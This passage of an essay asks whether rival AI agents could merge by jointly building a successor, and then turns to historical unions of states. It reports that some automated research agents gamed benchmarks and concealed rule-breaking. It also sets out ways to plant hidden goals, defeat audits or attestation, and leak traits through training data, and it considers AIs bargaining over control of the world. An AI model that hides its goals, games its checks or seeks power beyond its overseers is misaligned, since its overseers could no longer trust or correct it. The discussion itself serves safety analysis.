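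Undeclared assets cause a similar problem. Suppose B hides 10 of its 50 units. The successor gets 90, which pooling raises to 108, and spends 54 on each goal. B's goal also gets the hidden 10, so it receives 64 instead of 60. A's goal gets 54, which is more than A could have spent on it alone but less than B promised. A and B could deter this by having the successor look for hidden assets and cut the offender's share to 50 if it finds any. Hiding the units would then leave B worse off on average if the chance of discovery was above 4/14, or about 29%. The penalty works even though B will have shut down by then, because B cares how far its goal is achieved afterwards. However, A would gain if it could plant evidence of hidden assets that seemed to belong to B.

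Delayed sabotage is harder to deter. B might hand over every factory but leave a fault in the control software that stops the factories from making paperclips a year later. Both sides will have completed their transfers by then, so the condition in Dai's rule will have been met and the rule won't deter the sabotage. The successor could inspect and repair the factories, but B will have had much longer to hide the fault. Returning the factories wouldn't help either, because A and B would no longer exist.

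A flaw in the successor's hardware or building tools could disable the conditional rule. In a 1984 lecture, computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can insert a back door into a program whose source code looks clean. A and B could therefore agree on every line of the successor's code and still build a program that does something different. If they both bought their tools from C, they might both miss the same back door.

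Building the successor at a neutral site makes some kinds of cheating harder. One participant in the discussion argued that watching a new machine on neutral ground is much easier than inspecting a rival's computers, because neither side controls the surroundings or has to expose its existing systems. This is the best argument for joint construction over ordinary inspections, but watching the site would not reveal hidden copies or undeclared factories elsewhere.

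People also disagree about whether inspectors can catch a cheat as intelligent as they are. One participant who thought they could compared the problem to airport security, which only has to make smuggling difficult enough that an honest trip is more attractive, even if some smugglers are cleverer than its designers. Someone replied that airports know roughly what they are looking for, whereas an AI facing an unfamiliar rival may not, and the losing AI could be eliminated. In another discussion, someone with business experience said that almost every deal he had seen involved some cheating, which took a new form each time. A supporter of mergers answered that AIs could devise a very secure process themselves. That is possible, but AIs could also devise better ways to cheat.

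### Attested hardware and proofs of training

Working versions of some of the tools that A and B would need already exist. One is the enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents secret from the rest of the machine. The hardware can sign a statement of which code the enclave has loaded, using a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation.

An enclave normally protects a customer from the company that owns the computer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the owner can't read the customer's data in memory or replace the code it promised to run. A double-blind evaluation of an AI model needs the same guarantees between two users of one machine, which is closer to the position of A and B. The standard illustration of this kind of problem is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who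 is richer without revealing how much they have. To get these guarantees, the two users agree beforehand on open-source code for the enclave to run. MINT Research describes one evaluation, run with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that used a private set of prompts designed to elicit harmful content.

This resembles the confirmation step of a merger on a small scale, and it is decent evidence that two parties can use agreed code to share a computer without showing each other everything. But an evaluator and a developer face legal and reputational consequences if they cheat, and neither is handing over all its assets, as merging agents would.

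Attestation also depends on the signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including attestation keys. With an attestation key, an attacker can sign false statements about what a machine is running. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which an ordinary cloud customer is unlikely to have. But if B offers A an attestation from a computer in B's own building, B has that access.

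If the successor is a trained model, A and B will also want to know how it was trained. The trainer can save the model at regular intervals and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved version. An inspector then reruns some of the training segments between saved versions and checks that the results match. If A reruns 100 of 10,000 segments at random, it will almost certainly catch B if B has tampered with 500 of them, but has only a 1% chance if B has tampered with one. Small numerical differences between chips can make even an honest rerun slightly different, so a careful cheat could disguise some tampering as chip differences.

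A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the private data used, could cover every step. But generating these proofs is slow. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Newer systems may well be faster, but leading models are many thousands of times larger and train for very many steps.

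Even a perfect proof of training would show only that a certain procedure produced a certain model. It wouldn't show that the model has the agreed goals, that the training data contained no hidden trap, or that B didn't train another model somewhere else. Attestation has similar limits, since a genuine signature from one machine gives A no information about machines it doesn't know exist.

### Who could act as referee?

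Dai's scheme was attractive partly because it would let AIs enforce agreements without a trusted third party. In practice, a third party could still help by providing the building site, holding assets during the handover, or making the hardware. Anyone who relies on attestation already trusts the chip manufacturer.

A third party with no stake in the result is hard to find. In the example of A, B and C, the obvious outsider is C, which will face a stronger enemy if the merger succeeds. C would therefore have a strong incentive to falsely report that B was cheating.

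Each merger also leaves fewer independent agents to act as referees, and Dai asked in 2008 who would referee when only two blocs were left. Joint construction was partly an answer to this, because it replaces the referee with two parties who watch each other. But the last two blocs would have nobody to hold their assets during the handover, and each would know that the other was the only obstacle to controlling everything.

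The two AIs could try to build a referee together. One forum participant imagined a watchdog program whose code both AIs can read. It would have access to each AI's code and goals but publish only whether each is following the rules, or that it lacks the resources to tell. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that, with artificial general intelligence and enough investment, people could build institutions that would very probably pursue almost any chosen values faithfully until something external stopped them. If this is right, such an institution could referee a merger.

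That claim is about technical feasibility, and two rivals would still have to be sure that they had built the right institution. A simple watchdog would be easier to check than a successor that has to run everything, and the AIs could test the watchdog on small deals before trusting it with a large one. It would still need hardware that both sides trusted, and it could inspect only the copies and factories it knew about.

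## Can neural networks be combined and checked in this way?

When Dai proposed mergers in 2008, it was natural to imagine an AI as a program with its goal written in its code. Two such programs could read out their utility functions, agree on how much weight each gets, and give the weighted sum to a successor. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, with billions of parameters that training adjusts until the network behaves roughly as its developers want. No single parameter records how much the network values paperclips. If A and B are networks, each could learn from a jointly watched building site exactly which parameters the other runs on, and still might not know what the other wants.

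A reader of Dai's 2019 post on coordination objected that even if an advanced AI acts like an expected-utility maximiser, its neural network may encode the utility function in a form that is hard to write down. In another discussion, a sceptic thought that AIs reading each other's code might be like humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

Dai had expected the objection and replied that the AIs wouldn't have to write their utility functions down. Each could isolate the part of its network that encodes the function, and the successor could optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. AIs that can't isolate such a part could fall back on negotiating a compromise and training a new system to pursue it.

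### Averaging two value networks

Suppose A has isolated a network that reads a description of an outcome and returns a score, and B has done the same. The successor adds w times A's score to (1 − w) times B's score and picks the plan with the highest total. Neither AI needs to understand how the other's network computes its scores. If A's scores run from 0 to 10 and B's from 0 to 1,000, the AIs can correct for the difference in scale when they choose w.

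Errors in the scores are harder to correct. Suppose the successor compares 1,000 plans that are equally good for A, and A's network gives each one a score with a small random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the plan with the highest score will look better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations. A more capable successor can compare more plans, so it will find larger errors. A might have recognised such a plan as a mistake, but a successor that takes the score as its goal has no reason to reject it.

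The scores may not even be consistent with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between keeping the first and trading it for the second plus $10. When checked this way, the models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. These were judgments about other people's preferences, so they don't show that a model's own goals are inconsistent. But they are a reason not to assume that any number a network returns is a utility.

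### Do language models have preferences to combine?

The best evidence that neural networks have utility functions comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted utilities to predict each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, as an expected-utility maximiser would. On open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

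Mazeika and colleagues also found that a linear formula could predict these utilities from a model's internal activity. In larger models, it worked almost as well as fitting the utilities to the choices directly. This supports Dai's idea that AIs could find their utility functions inside their networks. But predicting a utility doesn't show which parts of the network produce it, or whether those parts would work on their own.

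The larger models' utilities also resembled each other more, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. Similar agents have less to bargain over in a merger, but matching scores can still reflect conflicting interests, because many of the outcomes concern the model itself. If A and B both give a high score to "you gain power", each is scoring its own gain in power.

Critics have questioned what these experiments measure. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) suggests that such rankings depend on forcing the model to choose. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, a model rated the lives of people from different countries unequally. Adding a neutral option made its ratings more uniform.

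The setting also affects how a model trades one outcome against another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on similar choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the exchange rates between them changed by a median factor of 2.47. This is a large change for a merger. Suppose A would give up one northern factory for four southern ones in one setting, but a change of this size means it would need about ten in another. A successor built on the first rate would accept six southern factories for a northern one, which would be a bad trade for A by the second rate.

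In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) doubt that a model has only one ranking. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found more inconsistency than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

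These models are fairly small, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that preferences become more coherent with scale. But if the result also holds for larger models, A is already something like one of Ngo's coalitions. The parties would then have to decide whether the successor should inherit A's average ranking or the whole mixture.

A merger also needs goals that affect what an AI does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of their held-out choices. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry won. Blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

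The models had room to improve, because a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to some consequences, doing worse work when winning would fund something harmful. But they didn't work harder for the outcomes they had said they preferred. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly finds that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its actions much better than the preferences it states.

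Present models have preferences in the sense that their answers to simple questions form a fairly orderly pattern. It's much less clear that they have stable goals they would fight for, bargain over or hand over their assets to advance. This makes them poor stand-ins for A and B, but it is weak evidence about whether future systems trained to pursue long-term goals would have the same instability.

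### What engineers call model merging

Engineers already practise "model merging", and the term has caused some confusion. In one forum exchange, a sceptic wrote that current AIs can't merge with each other, and someone replied that engineers routinely merge models by manipulating their parameters directly. The sceptic had meant merging two agents into one that pursues a combination of their values, and doubted that model merging reliably does this.

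In its simplest form, the method averages each parameter of one network with the matching parameter of another. It usually needs networks with a shared ancestor, and a small example shows why. Suppose a network scores an outcome with p paperclips and t thumbtacks. Its first internal unit passes on p, its second passes on t, and the output is three times the first unit plus the second, or 3p + t. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order and also returns 3p + t. After their parameters are averaged, both units pass on (p + t)/2, and the output is twice the first plus twice the second. The merged network therefore returns 2p + 2t, even though both original networks return 3p + t.

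When copies of one network receive different further training (fine-tuning), their units tend to keep the same roles, so averaging the copies works much better than averaging networks trained independently. *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tuned copies of a model on different rewards and then interpolated between their parameters, so that the balance between objectives could be chosen after training. It reported that this efficiently produced Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

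Here a setting of 0.5 means halfway between two sets of parameters, which doesn't guarantee that the new model gives each objective half the weight. A and B therefore couldn't enter their bargained w and expect to get the successor they had agreed on. They would have to test many mixtures to see what each one does.

Others combine the rewards during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that adjusting the weight on each objective as the model learns consistently beat training with fixed weights. On mathematics problems, the weight on accuracy kept growing, apparently because accuracy was harder to learn than clarity or conciseness. This makes sense for a developer who wants all three, but for A and B, the weights used in training can then differ from those in their agreement. B might object if A's goal kept gaining weight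 because it was harder to learn.

A rule much closer to bargaining appears in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. For each benchmark, they measured

(trained model's score − original score)/(best possible score − original score),

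and took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results and then takes a root. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80% of one gap and none of the other scores 0, while a method that closes 40% of both scores 0.4. An ordinary average would rate them equally. The rule amounts to Nash's solution, with the original model's scores as the disagreement point.

For each of ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In separate week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents reduced all ten failures at once.

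These techniques are useful for building a successor that pursues several objectives. But in each case, a single developer chose the objectives, owned the models and could discard the result. No objective was represented by an agent that could refuse the deal or threaten war. The original models gave up no assets and could keep running afterwards. The experiments therefore don't test the parts of a merger that depend on two agents agreeing.

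Merging doesn't guarantee an honest result either. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a form of merging to make deceptive models in *AuditBench*. They trained one small add-on to give a model a hidden behaviour and another to teach it not to confess, then combined the two by adding their parameters.

### Could either side find a hidden goal?

If A and B train a successor on a compromise, they need to know whether it learned that compromise or something else. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a goal in a model and others try to find it. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers. Three of four teams found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also study its parameters and training data.

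This is encouraging for joint construction, since A would see everything that went into the successor. But the result came from one model and a handful of teams. *AuditBench* tests auditing on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

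The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. In that tool, another model wrote many different openings of a text, and the model under investigation continued them outside its usual chat format. Tools that examined the network's internal activity helped less, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The training method greatly affected how well auditing worked. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. It helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers used their stronger method of training against confession. If B wanted to hide a goal in the successor, it would pick the combination of training methods that is hardest to audit.

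An auditor with ten guesses also has an easier job than A, which would have to decide which of ten suspicions, if any, justified cancelling the merger. All the models in the benchmark were hiding something, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest one. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model working with a limited budget, and A could presumably put far more effort into such an important decision.

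### Training data that carries a hidden trait

Even if A reads every line of the data that B supplies for the successor and finds nothing about thumbtacks, that check might not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number or a separator and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

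Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one of their experiments with wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard instructions that had accompanied the training data. The effect also depended on the size of the add-on they trained, and disappeared when they trained the whole network.

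Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect by training a whole network, although it had only 160 million parameters. They also tested whether teacher and student must be related. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that the two must start from the same parameters. Tang and colleagues found some transfer without this, but it was far weaker:

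| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The controls are students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the data covers many subjects, as a successor's surely would.

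Averaging the parameters of two networks usually requires that they share an ancestor, but a shared ancestor also makes hidden transfer strongest. A and B could instead start the successor from fresh random parameters, but they would lose the easiest way of combining their networks and have to train the successor from the beginning.

B's preferences might leak into the data even if B is honest, since the teacher in these experiments doesn't try to hide a message in the numbers. A small leak could matter a lot if the agents' utilities are linear. When A and B divided 100 identical units, moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 gave everything to A.

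A can try to defend itself by paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers, which has destroyed the signal in some experiments. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random from the teacher's overall frequencies, 40–92% of the effect survived in one family of small models. If A's own network does the paraphrasing, B also has to worry about A's preferences leaking into the data.

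A could instead inspect the successor after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a method that identifies a trait from the changes to the student's parameters, without the training data. It also raises a doubt about the earlier experiments. If a student trained by an owl-loving teacher names owls as its favourite animal, it may have acquired the teacher's preference, or it may just have become more likely to mention owls. A transferred preference would be a much greater threat to a merger. The experiments are good evidence that reading the data isn't a sufficient check, but they don't show that B could plant a complex, long-term goal this way.

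### Would more capable AIs find this easier?

A and B might be much better than human researchers at training a successor and checking its goals. The automated researchers of August 2026, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, offer some support for this. After about six hours of searching on average, their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced humans. The humans had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on.

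The agents had trusted benchmarks, which A and B would lack, because the experiment deliberately used failures that researchers already know how to measure. A and B would first have to agree on how to test whether the successor has the right goal, and each could try to design a test that its preferred successor would pass.

The agents also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some concealed that they had broken a rule. The monitors had a great deal of access. B would also have far stronger reasons to cheat than these agents, which had only a benchmark score to gain.

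Greater capability could also make a system harder to check. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it would be one of the easier ways for A to learn what B or the successor is planning. But a more capable model might plan without writing everything down, or write a misleading account. A merger depends on whether checking improves faster than concealment, and nobody knows if it will.

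Supporters of mergers also expect progress because they think an AI that improves itself will probably end up with an explicit utility function, or some other stable record of its values. This would protect it from manipulation and accidental changes. Dai added that AIs with cleanly separable utility functions could merge more easily. He argued that this would let them outcompete AIs whose goals are mixed in with the rest of the system, provided the merging AIs were nearly as intelligent.

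Ngo initially doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions would be competitive, for much the same reason that hand-written symbolic AI can't compete with neural networks. He then noticed that companies come fairly close to having an explicit utility function, since they aim to maximise shareholder value, and that this helps them raise money and merge. He concluded that the most important factor is whether an agent's goals are legible, meaning that others can understand them. An agent doesn't need to maximise expected utility, and a neural network could do so and still have illegible goals.

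This would favour agents with simple goals. A paperclip maximiser is easier to read, and to represent in a successor, than an agent with thousands of competing concerns. Dai worried that this advantage would push other agents to simplify their goals before they properly understood them. Ngo was more hopeful, because most existing agents don't want their goals simplified and so have a reason to coordinate against this pressure. These are all predictions about systems that don't exist, and none of the experiments on present networks tests them.

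### When one side is much more capable

So far A and B have been roughly equal in ability. But in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, an American company's Agent-5 and a weaker AI from the Chinese company DeepCent jointly build a successor whose values mix both of theirs. Gatlen, in a long response to the scenario, finds this implausible because even a few months' lead could leave one AI far more intelligent than the other. The weaker AI would then struggle to tell whether its partner was deceiving it about their successor.

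Gatlen compares this to what economists call a lemon problem. Used-car buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a price that reflects the risk, and the owner of a good car may refuse to sell at that price. The war example from the bargaining section shows how the problem could prevent a merger. A expects 0.56 from a war and B expects 0.24, and an honest merger would give them 0.66 and 0.34. Suppose A is much more capable and does most of the design work. B thinks the successor will keep the deal with probability q, and if it doesn't, B's goal gets nothing.

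B accepts 0.34 only if 0.34 × q is more than 0.24, so q must be above about 71%. If q is 60%, B needs a share of more than 0.40. An honest A would still prefer this to war, because it could keep almost 0.60. But if q is below about 55%, B needs more than 0.44, and A does better by fighting. The merger then fails even if A is honest. A can't fix this by offering more, since a dishonest A would promise B anything.

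B could look for ways to check work that it couldn't have done itself, since some problems are much easier to check than to solve. For example, it could verify a mathematical proof that it would never have found. It could also insist that A explain every part of the design, and reject anything it couldn't follow. Chen and colleagues similarly required their agents to describe each method before seeing any results, and a monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, so this doesn't show that a weaker model could do the checking.

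Nobody knows how to state "this network pursues the goals we agreed on" as a theorem, so proofs may not help with the most important question. A design simple enough for B to follow might also waste much of A's ability, and A would count that against merging. If they planned for the successor to improve itself later, B would have to trust improvements it would never see.

Gatlen thinks that even a single AI would hesitate to replace itself. In the scenario, the earlier Agent-4 takes about a month to align Agent-5 well enough to hand over power to it, and Gatlen gives this a 7.4% chance of being feasible. He also gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. He says these numbers are intuitions, so the decimal places don't indicate real precision. But the underlying point is good, because an AI that can't reliably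 pass on its own goals can hardly promise to pass on another AI's as well.

He suggests instead that the two AIs gamble on which of them survives. Suppose a fight would destroy both with 50% probability, leave Agent-5 in control with 40% and leave DeepCent's AI in control with 10%. They could instead agree to a lottery that deletes DeepCent's AI with 80% probability and Agent-5 with 20%. This doubles each side's chance of winning. It also avoids the problems of extracting values and checking a new mind, because the winner already exists and keeps its own goals. The AIs would still have to make sure that the lottery was fair and that the loser had deleted every copy of itself. Gatlen doubts that they could do this without a more powerful third party to enforce the result.

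## What happened when states and firms merged instead of allying?

States and firms have often merged when they could have signed an alliance or contract instead. Their record is the closest we have to direct evidence on whether merging works better than allying. An important difference from the AI proposal is that the people who ran the two states or companies still exist after the merger.

### Why states unite

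The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that a federation is a bargain between leaders with military aims. In Bednar's summary, the leaders who propose it want to expand but aren't quite strong enough to conquer their neighbours, who agree because they fear invasion by someone else.

*Alliances Versus Federations* (1994) addresses why threatened states sometimes federate and sometimes just ally. An alliance has to enforce itself, so each member stays only while it benefits, whereas a federation creates a higher authority to enforce its terms. The paper assumes that states federate only when they can't form a stable alliance, or when the stable one is worse than some unstable one. The gains from federating must also outweigh the loss of sovereignty.

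Parent's *Uniting States* (2011) similarly describes unions as coalitions of last resort against a dangerous rival. Parent thinks the threat must be serious enough to justify giving up independence, but not so overwhelming that uniting wouldn't help. It must also look permanent and endanger the members about equally, because a safer state has less reason to join. Even then, states need a crisis that makes the danger obvious and leaders who can win over the people whose support they need. His cases are the United States, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway, and Gran Colombia. Only the first two unions still exist. Gran Colombia, a South American republic, broke up around 1830, and Sweden and Norway separated in 1905.

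Rector's *Federations* (2012) offers an explanation closer to Dai's. States can in principle get the same wealth or security from an alliance or a customs union, but this may leave some of them open to extortion by their partners. States that expect to be vulnerable refuse to cooperate until the others accept a federal constitution. On this account, states federate as much from fear of their partners as from fear of an enemy. Rector's cases include Australia, which federated without New Zealand, and failed unions in East Africa and the Caribbean.

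Daniel Ziblatt's *Structuring the State* (2006) examines what makes a federation feasible. In the nineteenth century, unifiers in both Germany and Italy wanted a federation, but only Germany got one. Ziblatt attributes this to the German states' working parliaments and administrations, which could negotiate a union and go on governing inside it. Most of the Italian states lacked such institutions. Bednar finds this a convincing account of how federations begin, but notes that Ziblatt doesn't try to explain which ones last.

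### England and Scotland, 1707

England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. In 1701, after Queen Anne's last surviving child died, the English Parliament chose a German princess and her heirs to succeed Anne, without consulting Scotland. According to Scottish Archives for Schools' *Relations Worsen*, the Scottish Parliament responded by passing a law to pick a different monarch unless Scotland got freedom of trade. England was at war with France and feared that a Stuart king in Edinburgh would ally with the French. In 1705 it threatened to ban imports of Scottish cattle, sheep, coal and linen unless Scotland opened negotiations for a union by December.

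The French threat fits Parent's theory, but much of the pressure came from the two future partners, which fits Rector's better. Because of that pressure, "voluntary" somewhat overstates how freely they merged.

Scotland received 16 seats in the House of Lords and 45 in the House of Commons, where England kept its 513. Scotland therefore had about 8% of the Commons, which was low for a country with roughly a sixth of the joint population. But under Article IX of *The Treaty (or Act) of Union, 1707*, Scotland would pay only £48,000 in land tax, or 2.3% of the total, when England paid about £1,997,763. Each side could therefore argue, using a different measure of size, that the deal was unfair to it. England also provided almost £400,000, known as the Equivalent, to help Scotland take on a share of the joint debt and to repay Scots who had lost money in a failed colony. According to Royal Collection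 Trust's *Articles of Union between Scotland and England, 1706*, Scottish duties on alcohol were to pay this money back.

Scottish members had 8% of the votes in the new parliament and could be outvoted on any question, so Scotland's legal guarantees mattered more than its seats. Under the *Union with England Act 1707*, Scotland kept its courts, its Presbyterian church and its universities. The new parliament could change Scottish private law only for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland. But that same parliament, with its large English majority, would judge what was useful to Scots.

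History of Parliament's *England, Scotland and the Treaty of Union, 1706-08* (2026) describes how supporters of union avoided an early test of public opinion by having the old Scottish Parliament pick Scotland's first 45 members of the new House of Commons. Nearly all of them had backed the treaty. Within a few years, Scottish members were often accusing British ministers of failing to honour it. In 1712 the British Parliament let landowners choose parish ministers again, which many Scots thought violated the guarantee to their church. The following year, a motion in the Lords to end the union failed by only four votes. In 1747, after the last Jacobite rising, Parliament abolished most of the hereditary courts that Article XX of the treaty had protected as their owners' property, although it compensated the owners.

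Most of the other guarantees held. Scotland still has its own courts, private law and national church. One plausible reason is that judges, lawyers and congregations remained in Scotland and would have fought to keep all three, while the owners of hereditary courts had few supporters left by 1747.

The treaty united the kingdoms "forever after" and provided no way to leave. In practice, Scotland has needed the British government's consent to leave. The government agreed to the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, in which 55% of voters chose to stay.

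### The American states, 1781 to 1861

The thirteen American states began with something close to an alliance. The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, set up a "league of friendship" in which each state had one vote in Congress. Congress couldn't levy taxes, so it asked the states for money, which they often paid late or not at all. Changing the Articles required every state's agreement, so Rhode Island alone blocked a 5% import duty in 1782.

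British troops stayed in forts on American territory, and Spain closed the lower Mississippi to American shipping in 1784. In 1786, indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms, and Congress couldn't raise the money to respond. This was the kind of crisis Parent's theory requires, although it came from inside the country.

The constitution of 1787 created a federal government that could tax people directly. The delegates settled how much weight each state would have by basing seats in the House of Representatives on population and giving every state two senators. No amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The delegates counted three-fifths of enslaved people, who couldn't vote, toward a state's population, which gave the slave states extra seats in the House. The states kept their own governments, courts and militias.

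The Articles of Confederation described the union as perpetual and required every state to agree to any change. The founders broke that rule by letting the new constitution take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. The new union was also meant to be permanent, but the constitution had no provision on whether a state could leave.

Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, notes that Riker thought the United States was a centralised federation from its founding. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004), in *Designing Federalism*, disagree at least about how secure that centralisation was. They argue that a constitutional clause can't guarantee its own enforcement and becomes a "parchment barrier" unless politicians have their own reasons to respect it. In their view, only the Civil War settled that federal law was supreme over state law.

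The North came to outweigh the South even though the union's rules stayed the same. In 1790 the population was split about evenly between North and South. By 1860 the free states had about 19 million people and the slave states about 12 million, nearly 4 million of them enslaved. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency that year without a single electoral vote from a slave state. South Carolina seceded in December, and ten other states followed in 1861 to protect slavery. Lincoln had promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed, but he couldn't bind a later and larger northern majority. This is Powell's commitment problem, in which the declining side fights before it gets weaker, and it arose inside a union more than seventy years old.

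The seceding states could fight because the union had left them with governments, territory and armed men. The war killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

### Egypt and Syria, 1958 to 1961

The United Arab Republic came much closer to a complete merger than the other two unions, but it lasted only three and a half years. *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (Schwartz, 2019) describes how it began. Syria had had four military coups since 1949. Iraq wanted to annex it, and Turkey massed 50,000 troops on its border in September 1957. The Ba'ath, a socialist party that wanted a single Arab state, feared a communist takeover and held only 20 of the 142 seats in Syria's parliament.

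The Ba'ath turned to sympathetic army officers, who went to Cairo to demand a union and told their political superiors only after they had decided to go. Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president, had said that union was years away, and he had never visited Syria. But refusing would have damaged his reputation as the champion of Arab unity, so he agreed, on terms that the Syrians were by then too committed to reject. The union would be total, all parties except his own would dissolve, and the Syrian army would leave politics. A referendum approved the union with an official majority of 99.9%, which Schwartz suspects is somewhat inflated.

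Syria got 200 of the 600 seats in the new assembly, though it had less than a fifth of Egypt's population, but the assembly had little power. The president and the minister of war were Egyptians, and the capital was Cairo. Country Studies' *United Arab Republic* reports that the Ba'ath had expected Nasser to dissolve all parties but thought it would have a special role because it shared his views. The terms of the merger did not guarantee it that role.

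Egyptian officials then moved into Syria in large numbers. According to Time's *Middle East*, Syrian officers who protested were posted deep inside Egypt, and the Ba'ath's ministers eventually resigned together. On 28 September 1961, Syrian officers rebelled and announced that Syria was leaving the union. Sorby (2009) recounts in *The Separatist Period in Syria, 1961-1963* that Nasser considered intervening but changed his mind when resistance to the coup faded. The union had no exit clause, but Syria was able to leave because Syrian soldiers were still in the country.

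### How much can a few unions show?

Schwartz uses this case against Parent. The two countries were not equally exposed to danger, and the Ba'ath was at least as worried about Syrian communists as about foreign armies. Parent leaves the case out because he doesn't regard a union between such unequal states as voluntary, but the weaker state pushed for it. The exclusion also looks inconsistent, since he includes Sweden and Norway, whose union followed a Swedish invasion in 1814.

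With so few cases, excluding one can change the result. Schwartz admits a related weakness in his own study. He looked only at a union that formed, and threats like Syria's often exist without producing one, so he can't say which conditions are sufficient. Rector's failed cases help, although there are only a handful.

The unions that did form aren't a fair sample to compare with alliances either. If states unite only when no stable alliance is available, unions start in harder circumstances than alliances do. A high failure rate among unions wouldn't show that alliances between the same states would have lasted longer. Britain's survival also doesn't show that England and Scotland couldn't have managed with a treaty.

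### Why a firm buys its partner

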